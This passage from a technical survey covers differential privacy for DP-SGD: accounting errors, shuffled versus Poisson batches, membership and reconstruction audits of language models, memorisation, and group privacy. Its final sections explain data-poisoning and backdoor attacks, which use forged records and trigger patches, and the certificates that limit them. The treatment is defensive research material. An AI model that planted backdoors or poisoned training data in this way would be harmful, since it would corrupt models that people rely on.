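Gomez and colleagues give mu = 1.57 in their text and figures, but a table in the same paper lists mu = 1.3 for the CIFAR-10 model with epsilon = 8. Both values cannot be correct for schedule B. The table's value was probably calculated with a sampling rate of 16,384/60,000, which wrongly includes the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that are reserved for testing and never enter a batch. The limit formula for mu, which is accurate enough here because the noise is high and the run is long, gives 1.30 at that rate and 1.56 at the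 correct rate of 16,384/50,000.

The other three entries in that row of settings fit the same explanation:

| Published epsilon | Sigma | Steps | Accuracy | mu in the table | mu with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 906 | 56.8% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 24 | 1,156 | 65.9% | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,765 | 73.5% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 2,000 | 81.4% | 1.3 | 1.57 |

All four printed values match a sampling rate calculated with 60,000 images instead of 50,000, so the table appears to understate mu by about a sixth. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, mu = 1.3 would limit the attacker to identifying 51 percent of members, ten points below the correct bound. The paper does not comment on the difference. The values calculated with 50,000 images are the ones to use. The error does not affect the argument for reporting mu, but it shows that a single parameter is reliable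 only if the sampling rate entered into the accountant is correct.

### Poisson sampling on paper, shuffling in practice

A wrong sampling rate is easy to correct, but a wrong sampling method is harder to correct and affects every total for schedule B. The accountants used to compute epsilon, the Rényi divergences and mu all assume Poisson sampling, although many training programs shuffle the data instead. If that assumption is wrong, converting one measure into another does not correct the error.

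Shuffling is popular for practical reasons. Poisson sampling needs random access to the data, which is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory, and it produces batches of different sizes, which standard software handles badly. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that leading implementations often shuffle but report privacy as though they had used Poisson sampling. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) says many large-scale implementations still use shuffled batches.

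Shuffling and Poisson sampling can give very different protection. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the privacy loss of shuffled training over several passes through the data, and found substantial gaps compared with Poisson sampling. They also developed a practical way to draw Poisson batches at scale, so the mismatch is avoidable. Tight accounting for shuffled batches is still an open problem, according to *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026).

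What can someone who has already trained with shuffled batches promise? One safe answer is to give no credit for the shuffle and assume that the attacker knows which batches held each image. Over schedule B's 2,000 steps, a shuffled program uses each image in about 655 batches. If neighbouring datasets differ by zeroing out one image, the full-batch rule applies to those 655 steps:

mu = √655 / 9.4 = 2.72

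The bound of 2.72 for the shuffled run corresponds to epsilon = 14.7 at delta = 10^-5. The run's owner can prove this bound with a simple calculation, but the run may be much more private, perhaps close to the 1.57 for Poisson sampling. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, an attacker could find up to 92 percent of members under the 2.72 bound, compared with 61 percent under the Poisson assumption.

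### A lower limit on the noise

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) examines how little noise shuffled training can use before the privacy guarantee becomes weak. It covers one pass through the data, split into M batches, with each record in exactly one batch.

As in the simple attack that exposed the limit formula for mu, the attacker isolates one noisy number per batch along the direction of Jane Smith's gradient. After division by the noise's standard deviation, all M numbers are standard normal draws if her record is absent. If it is present, one number, at an unknown position, is shifted up by 1/sigma. The attacker says she is in the data if the largest number exceeds 1/sigma.

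The test works when the shift is larger than anything noise alone would usually produce. The largest of M standard normal draws is typically a little below √(2 × ln M), which is 3.45 for 390 batches. If sigma is 0.29, the shift is also 3.45. The test then gives a false alarm in about 10 percent of passes and detects her record in about 55 percent. In general, Ertan and van Dijk prove that at least one of two things must hold:

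sigma ≥ 1/√(2 × ln M)

attacker's advantage ≥ ½ × (1 − 1/√(4π × ln M))

The second condition is stated as a distance between the trade-off curve and the line for random guessing. This distance equals the advantage divided by √2. With 390 batches, the advantage below the threshold is at least 44 percentage points.

More data hardly lowers the threshold for sigma, because the threshold depends on the square root of a logarithm. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for ImageNet's 1.3 million images and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images. Poisson sampling does not change the threshold, although it reduces the guaranteed advantage to 63 percent of its value under shuffling, since a given record has about a 37 percent chance of appearing in no batch during one pass.

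An advantage of 44 points does not in itself separate bad training from accepted practice. Schedule A allows 38 points and schedule B 57, though both have sigma far above the threshold. The theorem's own consequence for epsilon is mild as well, a minimum of about 0.95 for 390 batches. Runs at the threshold are much worse than this in the tail of the privacy loss, which the advantage does not measure. Ertan and van Dijk used accountants by Chua and colleagues to calculate how large epsilon must be at exactly the threshold, with delta = 1/n:

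| Data | Batch size | Sigma | Epsilon after 1 pass, at least | Epsilon after 25 passes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.29 | 19.5 | 219.2 |
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 1,024 | 0.26 | 24.6 | 268.1 |
| ImageNet-21k (14.2 million images) | 4,096 | 0.25 | 28.8 | 309.1 |

For CIFAR-10, the lower bound for shuffled batches is within 0.01 of an upper bound for batches whose order the attacker knows. At that noise level, shuffling adds almost no privacy.

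The threshold is therefore a minimum, not a target. The result rules out neither Schedule B nor VaultGemma, since each has a sigma above its threshold. Schedule B has about three batches per pass, which puts its threshold near 0.67, and its sigma of 9.4 is 14 times that. VaultGemma's sigma of 0.614 is nearly three times its threshold of about 0.22.

Ertan and van Dijk also argue that even this much noise damages the model. With shuffled batches of 128 images and sigma = 0.29, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy after 25 passes fell from 82.2 to 43.4 percent. A text classifier with 136 million parameters fell from 91.4 to 82.6 percent. These drops are weaker evidence than they seem of how much accuracy is lost to privacy, because the damage depends on the noise relative to the whole batch. Schedule B adds 32 times as much noise to each sum but spreads it over a batch 128 times as large, so the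 noise in the average gradient is about a quarter as strong, and its model reached 81.4 percent. In Ertan and van Dijk's runs, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lifted the accuracy after 25 passes from 43.4 to 61.9 percent, even though the threshold for sigma rose too. They tuned their settings to illustrate the effect of the noise, not to reach the best accuracy.

### Random allocation as a replacement

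Random allocation is another option for engineers who want manageable batches and a guarantee they can compute. For each record, the program picks k of the t training steps at random, independently of the other records, and uses the record in exactly those steps. Batch sizes then vary only slightly, and programs can cap them at a fixed size. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* describes random allocation as the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling.

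An accountant for random allocation has to add likelihood ratios, while the ordinary composition used for Poisson sampling adds their logarithms. This is because the attacker doesn't know which step used Jane Smith's record, so the overall likelihood ratio is an average over all the steps that might have. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) aims to make this calculation faster. It cites the most accurate analysis so far, which found random allocation slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings with the same Gaussian noise and average batch size.

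That result may be surprising, since Poisson sampling is the more random of the two. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) explains that Poisson sampling also randomises how often each record is used. In a run like VaultGemma's, a sequence enters four batches on average, but about one in a hundred enters ten or more and is much more exposed. When the noise is low, this extra exposure weakens privacy more than the additional randomness strengthens it. In schedule B the count varies little, with a standard deviation of 21 around a mean of 655, so random allocation should give nearly the same mu as Poisson sampling.

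Van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, derive guarantees for this method that need no accountant. For one pass with M batches, they define

mu = √((e^(1/sigma²) − 1) / (M − 1))

which contains the same exponential that breaks the sum rule for random batches. With enough batches, the attacker's advantage is very close to mu/√(2π). Over many passes the trade-off curve approaches the same Gaussian limit as for Poisson sampling. They also give a counterexample to show that their reduction to a simple worst case fails for shuffled batches. In a shuffle with fixed batch sizes, the place of one record affects the places left for the others.

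The proven bound for a finite run is much looser than the approximation, and it applies only if sigma is at least √(3/ln M), about 2.4 times the threshold below which privacy must be weak. In the main example, sigma is 1 and a pass over 11.4 million records has 1.14 million batches. The proven bound limits the attacker's advantage to 1 percentage point, while the approximation gives about 0.05 percentage points.

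Van Dijk and Ertan call this a meaningful guarantee, but as an (epsilon, delta) pair it is (0, 0.01), and that delta is about 114,000 times 1/n. The formula is useful for planning a run, but the hospital should publish a guarantee computed with a numerical accountant.

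## What the measures predict about attacks on trained models

Every privacy measure limits what an attacker could learn, but a hospital may also want to know how much its model will leak to the attacks people actually run. For schedule B, at a false positive rate of 10 percent, mu limits an attacker to finding 61 percent of members, while the (epsilon, delta) pair alone allows more than 99.9 percent. But a tighter limit is not necessarily a better guide to actual leakage. In experiments, leakage also depends on the learning rate and on which models the attacker can see, and the standard accounting ignores both.

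### Equal epsilon, different noise

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, compared accounting methods by attacking models trained with the noise each one requires. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on either 10,000 images or 10,000 shopping records. For each target epsilon, with delta fixed at 10^-5, they calculated the noise required under basic composition, advanced composition, zCDP and Rényi accounting. They then ran membership inference attacks on 10,000 members of the training set and 10,000 non-members.

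At equal epsilon, models trained under the newer definitions leaked more about their training data. For a neural network trained on images at epsilon = 1,000, one attack had an advantage of 3 percentage points under basic composition, 22 under zCDP and 28 under Rényi accounting. The definitions affected leakage only by changing the amount of noise, and basic composition requires far more noise for the same epsilon. In logistic regression on the same images, Rényi accounting at epsilon = 10 gave about the same accuracy and leakage as basic composition at epsilon = 500.

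The comparison is now mostly of historical interest because the best accounting methods agree closely. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, calculated the noise needed for epsilon = 4 and delta = 10^-6 over 500 steps, with batches of 4,096 from 180,000 examples. The noise multiplier was 1.01 with a Rényi accountant and 0.96 with two numerical accountants. Switching accountants weakens a patient's protection only if the engineer then reduces the noise.

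Jayaraman and Evans also found a wide gap between the privacy loss that the guarantees allow and the loss that attacks reveal. Models accurate enough to be useful had values of epsilon too high to give a meaningful guarantee, yet attacks on them had only modest success. Tighter accounting, which lowers the upper bound on privacy loss, and stronger attacks, which raise the lower bound, have closed part of the gap.

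### How an audit works

A privacy audit turns the success of an attack into a lower bound on epsilon. The auditor makes up an unusual example, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without it. An attack then guesses which models were trained on the canary. Since (epsilon, delta)-privacy limits the true positive rate to e^epsilon times the false positive rate, plus delta, the results imply

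epsilon ≥ ln( (true positive rate − delta) / false positive rate )

The auditor replaces the observed rates with cautious estimates, because an attack may do well by chance on a few hundred models. So with 512 models of each kind, the audit can show only that epsilon is at least about 5, even if the attack never makes a mistake.

The choice of privacy measure also affects what an auditor can infer from an attack. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 21.7 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. The formula gives epsilon ≥ 0.77. If the auditor assumes that the mechanism has a Gaussian trade-off curve, the same rates give mu = 0.5, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 2 at delta = 10^-5. The second figure is more informative for DP-SGD with a lot of noise, but it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

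Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, report the results of attacks on language models as an empirical mu. They calculate it at many attack thresholds, take the largest value and attach a confidence interval. They cite evidence that the estimate is fairly stable across thresholds except at the extremes. With 3,000 canaries in the training data and 3,000 held back, a perfect attack would score 7.17. Their main results are for models trained without differential privacy, which have no guarantee to test, so they use the empirical mu to compare leaks.

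Audits have come close to the proven epsilon under conditions that favour the attacker. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes audited values within about 30 percent of the proven epsilon in a range of settings. The same paper shows how much such results depend on the attack. Its training method filters out examples that appear to be outliers under the current private model. Whether an example is removed depends on the other examples only through that model, so neighbouring datasets stay neighbouring and the proven epsilon does not change. The audited epsilon fell to about zero when the audits used the usual kinds of planted training examples. Either the filtered models are more private than the theory can prove, or the existing tests miss the leak.

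### An audit of language models

Training hundreds of large language models for one audit costs too much. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski published a method that needs only one training run. The auditor inserts each of many canaries with probability one half and later guesses which ones were inserted. Under pure privacy with epsilon = 1, a guess is right at most 73 percent of the time. If about 81 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that epsilon is at least 1. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that the method may give a looser bound but is practical for larger models.

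In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied it to models fine-tuned with DP-SGD at epsilon = 4. The attacker sees only the final model's probabilities for chosen text, not its parameters or any intermediate model. Each of the 1,000 canaries is a string of random tokens followed by one new token that appears nowhere else in the data. A model that has never trained on the new token gives it a very low probability, so even a little training on a canary is easy to detect. The attacker makes 100 guesses, based on how well the model predicts each canary's last token.

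Training lasted 1,000 steps with a sampling rate of 0.1. On a set of conversations in which people describe themselves, the audits gave these lower bounds:

| Model | Audited epsilon, 95% confidence | Audited epsilon, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.96 | 0.86 |

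The paper's text gives an audited epsilon of 1.01 for the smallest GPT-2 at 99 percent confidence, but its tables give 0.66. When the canaries used ordinary random tokens instead of new tokens, the audited epsilon for that model was only 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, so a weak canary would have made the same training look almost perfectly private.

The true epsilon may be well above an audited value near 1, because the number of canaries and guesses limits how large an epsilon an audit can prove. For this noise schedule, an epsilon of 4 at delta = 10^-5 corresponds to a mu of about 0.92. An ideal attacker would see every update and receive, for each canary, one draw from N(0.92, 1) if it was inserted and from N(0, 1) if it was not. If this attacker guessed only on the 50 highest and 50 lowest of 1,000 draws, it would be right about 88 times in 100, which proves an epsilon of only about 1.5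 at 95 percent confidence. The GPT-2 XL audit therefore came close to the most that 1,000 canaries and 100 guesses could reveal. For image classifiers and other models, *UniAud* (2025) cites audited values of about 1.3 and 2.2 at the same proven epsilon of 4, the second for attackers who see inside the training process.

### Same guarantee, different memorisation

Hu and colleagues studied whether models repeat secrets from their training data, a leak that readers can see directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on emails from the energy company Enron and Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors. Within each comparison, all models had the same epsilon and delta but differed in batch size, number of steps and learning rate. The researchers left out models that had learned too little, because a model that learns nothing will not memorise secrets either.

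At epsilon = 8, some versions of the smaller Llama 2 model named the right genre for more than 80 percent of the authors tested, while others revealed very little. For GPT-2 at epsilon = 4, memorisation rose with the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size. Doubling the learning rate had the largest effect, and doubling the batch size had the smallest.

Rho and mu would not have distinguished those of these models that differ only in learning rate, because such runs have the same noise schedule and therefore the same epsilon, rho, mu and trade-off curve. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about the proposal to report mu.

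For steps and batch size, the noise multipliers that Hu and colleagues published allow a test. All six of these simulated schedules satisfy exactly the same pair, epsilon = 4 at delta = 10^-6, with 180,000 training examples:

| Batch size | Steps | Noise multiplier | Smallest valid rho | mu from the limit formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 150 | 0.80 | 117 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 0.96 | 270 | 0.71 |
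| 4,096 | 2,000 | 1.43 | 489 | 0.81 |
| 2,048 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 755 | 0.68 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 1.14 | 385 | 0.77 |
| 8,192 | 1,000 | 1.91 | 137 | 0.81 |

The values in the last column rise with both the number of steps and batch size, as memorisation did. Rho also rises with the number of steps, but it falls sharply as batch size grows, so it wrongly predicts that larger batches reduce memorisation.

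However, a mu fitted as Gomez and colleagues recommend must also cover the tail, which the limit formula leaves out, and the order of the runs reverses there. Hu and colleagues found that runs with fewer steps or smaller batches have a higher epsilon at deltas below 10^-6. The fitted mu is at least 0.84 for all six schedules and is highest for the runs that are safest by the limit formula. A single number can't show both patterns, though the full curve would.

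Even the full curve would not have helped much with the actual GPT-2 runs. Some used batches of 8,192 from only 33,508 emails, and batches that large relative to the dataset require so much noise that the curve is almost exactly Gaussian. At epsilon = 4, mu is about 0.92 and rho about 7, whether training lasts 125 steps or 1,000.

One reason for the mismatch is that the secrets were repeated across examples. One employee's phone and fax numbers and email address appeared together in 925 of the emails, but the guarantee covered one email at a time. The results of Hu and colleagues are therefore consistent with the DP-SGD guarantee, but they show that epsilon, rho and mu for one email are poor guides to whether a model will repeat a widely copied signature.

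Audits did not predict memorisation either. Hu and colleagues audited several GPT-2 models with the new-token canaries and found a rank correlation of −0.13 between audited epsilon and memorisation. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 increased memorisation but lowered the audited epsilon. The audited epsilon followed the model's accuracy more closely, probably because the attack relies on how well the model predicts its canaries.

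### When only the final model is released

The learning rate does not appear in standard privacy accounting because the accounting assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model. Such an attacker can recover each noisy gradient by subtracting one model from the next and dividing by the learning rate. A hospital that publishes only its final model reveals less, and the learning rate may then affect privacy.

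Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that in some cases the privacy loss stops growing however long training continues. Let n be the number of examples, T the number of steps, G the largest possible gradient length and s the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. Suppose the program also keeps the parameters inside a region of diameter W. Then, up to a constant factor,

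divergence(alpha) ≤ alpha × G² / (n² × s²) × min(T, W × n / (G × learning rate))

The first part is the usual bound, which grows with every step. The minimum stops that growth after a certain number of steps.

The proof compares training with and without Jane Smith's record. However long the two runs last, their parameters are never more than W apart. The proof therefore analyzes only the last stretch of training, which it treats the two runs as entering from different starting points. It counts the privacy loss from her record only during that stretch, while the noise added there gradually hides the difference in starting points. This works because the loss function is convex and smooth, so with a small enough learning rate, a gradient step on it never moves two sets of parameters further apart.

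The bound may stop growing too late to help. In the earlier logistic regression, there are 50,000 patients, gradients have length at most 1, and weights have length at most 4, so W = 8. At a learning rate of 1, the bound levels off after about 400,000 steps, again up to a constant factor, but Schedule A has only 100 steps. Once the bound has levelled off, a higher learning rate lowers it, because each step adds more noise to the parameters. Hu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate increased memorisation, but their networks were not convex and their runs were short.

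*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) removes the convexity requirement and proves a bound that levels off for a wider class of losses, though still over a bounded region. Such a bound can still be too high to be useful. No improvement can hold for all loss functions, because *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex one for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together.

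Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, offer an estimate in place of a proof. They pretend that the loss is linear, so that Jane Smith's gradient is the same at every step. The final model then depends only on the sum of all the updates. Measured along her gradient in units of the clipping norm, the attacker has to distinguish

without her record: N(0, T × sigma²)

with her record: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, T × sigma²)

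where the binomial term counts the batches that contain her record. For schedule B it averages 655, and the total noise has a standard deviation of 420, so mu is about 1.56. Standard accounting gives 1.57. With this much noise and such large batches, the heuristic predicts almost no benefit from hiding the intermediate models.

The prediction is very different when each example is used rarely and the noise per step is low. In VaultGemma's schedule, a sequence enters about four batches and the total noise has a standard deviation of 194. The heuristic gives an epsilon of about 0.1 at the published delta, while the proven bound is 2. An attacker who sees every step can look for the one update in which a sequence stands out, but in the final model that update is mixed with the noise of 100,000 others.

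Steinke and colleagues tested the heuristic with audits. For CIFAR-10 they trained 512 models with a canary and 512 without. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model from Google, with canaries made of tokens absent from its training text:

| Model and batch size | Standard epsilon | Heuristic epsilon | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
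| CIFAR-10, 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches appear much less private under standard accounting, but the audited values barely change with batch size. The heuristic predicts this pattern better. A mu or Rényi total from the standard analysis would overstate the effect of batch size just as epsilon does, because it assumes the same attacker, who sees every training step.

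The audited values are too low to confirm the heuristic's level. They came close to it only when Steinke and colleagues set the gradients of all the other examples to zero, so only noise hid the canary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) warns that such artificial datasets can ruin a model's accuracy and may not represent real threats.

Steinke and colleagues also built cases in which the heuristic underestimates epsilon. With three steps, q = 0.1, sigma = 1 and a particular regularisation term, the true epsilon is 2.27 while the heuristic gives 2.22. In a more extreme case, maliciously chosen training data make the model store its training history in its parameters, so the final model leaks as much as the standard analysis allows. A hospital can use the heuristic to compare training plans, but the guarantee it publishes should come from a proof.

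### Reconstructing a record

Learning the contents of Jane Smith's record is harder for an attacker than learning whether it was used. All the measures limit this attack too, but the false positive rate is replaced by the attacker's chance of guessing the record without the model.

Suppose the attacker knows every other record and has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing hers. After seeing a model trained on schedule B, the attacker's chance of success is at most:

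| Guarantee for schedule B | Highest chance of reconstruction |
|---|---|
| rho = 11.3 | 88% |
| epsilon = 8 at delta = 10^-5 | 0.30% |
| Rényi divergence of 4.91 at order 4 | 0.13% |
| mu = 1.57 | 0.07% |

The (epsilon, delta) pair was nearly useless against membership inference at a false positive rate of 10 percent, but it gives a strong limit when the attacker starts with a one in a million chance of guessing the record. Multiplying that chance by e^8 gives only about 0.3 percent. If the attacker had already narrowed the record down to ten candidates, the pair would allow almost certain success.

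These limits depend on an accurate estimate of the attacker's prior knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues measure this knowledge in reconstruction tests on language models. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and check whether it produces the next ten. They then subtract the successes on canaries that were never in the training data, because some endings can be guessed from ordinary language.

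Training settings affect reconstruction, as they did memorisation. Jamie Hayes and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that more steps or a higher sampling rate made reconstruction more successful under the same epsilon and delta. The trade-off curves of the simulated schedules show the same pattern. If the attacker starts with a 10 percent chance of success, the limit formula's mu allows about 23 percent after 150 steps and 32 percent after 2,000.

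Fisher information also limits how precisely an attacker can estimate a number in the record. In the logistic regression example under schedule A, changing Jane Smith's features by a small distance d produces a mu of at most 2d, so the Fisher information about any one feature is at most 2² = 4. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an unbiased estimate of the feature has a standard error of at least 1/√4, or 0.5. Such an estimate would be very rough, since the features lie between −1 and 1.

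The Fisher limit applies only to attackers whose guesses are unbiased, meaning right on average whatever the true value is. This rules out using outside knowledge. If a feature varies between patients with a standard deviation of only 0.1, an attacker can ignore the model, guess the average and have a typical error of 0.1. A hospital would have to combine the limit with what the attacker already knows before making any promise about how accurately the attacker can guess.

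Metric privacy suits an attacker who already knows most of the record. *Beyond Membership* (2025) develops audits for a related case, in which one record replaces another and the attacker sees only the final model. Suppose ten versions of Jane Smith's record are equally likely, all with the same diagnosis and all within 0.1 of one reference record. Under schedule A, the distance-based mu of 0.2 limits the attacker to a 14 percent chance of picking the right version, versus 10 percent by guessing. The ordinary replacement guarantee, with mu = 2, would allow 76 percent. The 14 percent limit no longer applies if the plausible versions are further apart or the attacker is unsure of the diagnosis.

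## Protection when several training examples are poisoned

A poisoning attack adds false examples to the training data to change how the model behaves, whereas membership and reconstruction attacks extract information about the data. An attacker might submit forged patient records to a hospital so that the trained model classifies Jane Smith as healthy. In a backdoor attack, a variant of poisoning, the false examples combine a wrong label with a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a scan. The trained model then behaves normally except on inputs that contain the trigger.

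Differential privacy limits these attacks without further assumptions, because its bounds hold whether the extra record comes from a real patient or an attacker. Suppose 1 percent of clean training runs under schedule A produce a model that classifies Jane Smith as healthy. One forged record can raise that to at most 9.2 percent.

Attackers usually plant more than one example. Group privacy is the guarantee for k examples, and as k grows it weakens much more under some privacy measures than under others.

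### From one example to k

For the (epsilon, delta) pair, the group formula follows from applying the definition k times. Start with the clean dataset and add the planted examples one at a time. Let P_i be the probability of E after training with i of them. The definition gives P_k ≤ e^epsilon × P_(k−1) + delta. Bounding P_(k−1) in the same way gives

P_k ≤ e^(2 × epsilon) × P_(k−2) + (1 + e^epsilon) × delta

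and continuing down to the clean dataset gives

P_k ≤ e^(k × epsilon) × P_0 + delta × (1 + e^epsilon + ... + e^((k−1) × epsilon))

So epsilon becomes k × epsilon, which is only linear growth, but delta grows exponentially.

For zCDP, Bun and Steinke prove that rho becomes k² × rho. Their proof uses a substitute for the triangle inequality. For two planted examples it is

divergence(alpha) ≤ (2 × alpha)/(2 × alpha − 1) × first divergence(2 × alpha − 1) + second divergence(2 × alpha)

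where the terms on the right each cover one added example. Under rho-zCDP, each term is at most 2 × rho × alpha, so the total is 4 × rho × alpha. The result is exact for Gaussian noise.

By the same inequality, a Rényi bound at order alpha for k examples requires a single-example bound at order k × alpha. Schedule B has a divergence of 4.91 at order 4, which gives a bound of about 11.5 at order 2 for two planted examples. Bounds for large groups require very high orders, where random batches no longer improve privacy.

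The rule is simplest for Gaussian differential privacy, where k poisoned examples change mu to k × mu. In full-batch training, these examples can move the clipped sum by at most k × C, and they reach that limit if their clipped gradients all have length C and point the same way. The noise stays the same, so the largest possible ratio of shift to noise is k times as large as for one example.

Schedule A has a mu of 1, a rho of 0.5 and an epsilon of 4.38 at delta = 10^-5 for one example. The group formulas give:

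| Planted examples | Epsilon | Delta | rho | mu | Largest attack advantage, from mu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.38 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 8.76 | 0.0008 | 2 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 13.14 | 0.065 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 17.52 | 5.2 | 8 | 4 | 0.95 |

The advantage is the most that the planted examples can add to the probability of any outcome. With four planted examples, the formula's delta exceeds 1, so the (epsilon, delta) pair no longer limits the advantage. Gaussian differential privacy still caps it at about 0.95, which is weak protection.

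An attacker who alters existing records does more damage per record than one who only adds or removes them. Each alteration counts as a removal and an addition, so four altered records can have a mu of 8 under schedule A.

### A second reason for a tiny delta

Group privacy is another reason, besides the 1/n rule, to keep delta very small. The group formula stops giving any protection when k reaches roughly 1 + ln(1/delta)/epsilon, which is 3.6 for schedule A. If a hospital with epsilon = 1 wants delta to be at most 10^-5 for ten planted examples, it needs a delta of about 8 × 10^-10 for a single example.

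Quoting a smaller delta for the same Gaussian noise helps less, because epsilon rises. For schedule A at delta = 10^-20, the formula covers five examples instead of three, but epsilon for those five is about 48, which is far too high to be useful.

The full privacy profile avoids this loss because the analyst can use a different pair for each added example. Suppose an outcome has a 1 percent chance after clean training. One pair from the profile limits it to 9.2 percent after the first planted example. Another pair, better suited to an event with probability 9.2 percent, limits it to 37.2 percent after the second. For schedule A, this process gives exactly the same limits as k × mu. The table compares them with the limits from a single pair and from rho, each applied to the outcome and its opposite to get the tightest result:

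| Planted examples | Limit from one (epsilon, delta) pair | Limit from rho | Limit from mu or the full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 58.5% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 99.997% | 99.3% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 99.99997% | 99.98% | 95.3% |

Group privacy actually collapses for some mechanisms, and Bun and Steinke point out that these mechanisms owe their accuracy to the collapse. The table of diagnoses described earlier, with epsilon = 1 and delta = 10^-6, lists a disease only if its noisy count exceeds about 14. Someone who submits forged records for 14 patients with an invented disease will get it listed about half the time. The hospital cannot prevent this without also hiding real diseases that 14 patients have.

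### Certificates against poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a defence. They give each model a cost that measures how far it is from what the attacker wants. If the cost is never negative and training is purely epsilon-private, then after k changes

average cost ≥ e^(−k × epsilon) × average cost after clean training

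With epsilon = 0.1, an attacker has to change at least seven examples to halve the cost. Under an (epsilon, delta) guarantee, the bound on the cost can fall to zero after finitely many changes. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses the group formula to bound how far k malicious participants can raise a model's confidence in any class.

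A bound on an average cost does not tell a patient whether her own diagnosis is safe. Later work therefore certifies individual predictions. The engineer trains many models with fresh noise and takes the majority vote. If a share p of all possible training runs predicts the winning class, then under Gaussian differential privacy the class keeps its majority as long as

k × mu < Φ⁻¹(p)

For p = 99 percent, the right-hand side is 2.33. Schedule A then certifies protection against two planted examples, and schedule B, with a mu of 1.57, against only one. A model can have a privacy guarantee that many researchers would accept but almost no certified protection against poisoning.

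*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) uses Rényi accounting for DP-SGD to certify individual predictions. It reports certificates for more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. However, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) identifies an error in the proof. The proof assumes that a whole group of poisoned examples moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most one clipping norm, but k examples can move it by up to k clipping norms.

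The effect of the error depends on the settings. For 50 planted examples in Saxena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training, the flawed formula gives a total Rényi divergence of 5.3 at order 2. The true worst case is about 6.1, so the formula understates the attacker's influence by about an eighth. The repaired Rényi formula is valid but gives more than 850,000, because it assumes that all 50 examples enter a batch whenever one of them does. Liu and colleagues' published certificates are therefore unproven, and the simplest correction is too loose to replace them.

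### The 2026 backdoor certificate

Saxena and colleagues use privacy profiles instead. They split k changes into every possible combination of additions and removals. For each combination, they model how many of the changed examples enter a batch, which follows a binomial distribution. They then compute the profile of the whole run with the accountant of Doroshenko and colleagues. If the winning class has a share of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, the prediction is safe when every combination satisfies

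max over epsilon of e^(−epsilon) × (p₁ − delta(epsilon)) + max over epsilon of e^(−epsilon) × (1 − p₂ − delta(epsilon)) > 1

The first term is the lowest share the winner can have after poisoning. The second is the lowest combined share of all classes except the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the test image. Saxena and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to that image and treat this as one more private step, so the privacy accountant can combine it with the training steps.

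They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it with DP-SGD for eight passes through the data, with sigma = 3 and an average batch size of 128. On both datasets, they certified higher accuracy under poisoning with their accounting than with the Rényi-based accounting of Liu and colleagues.

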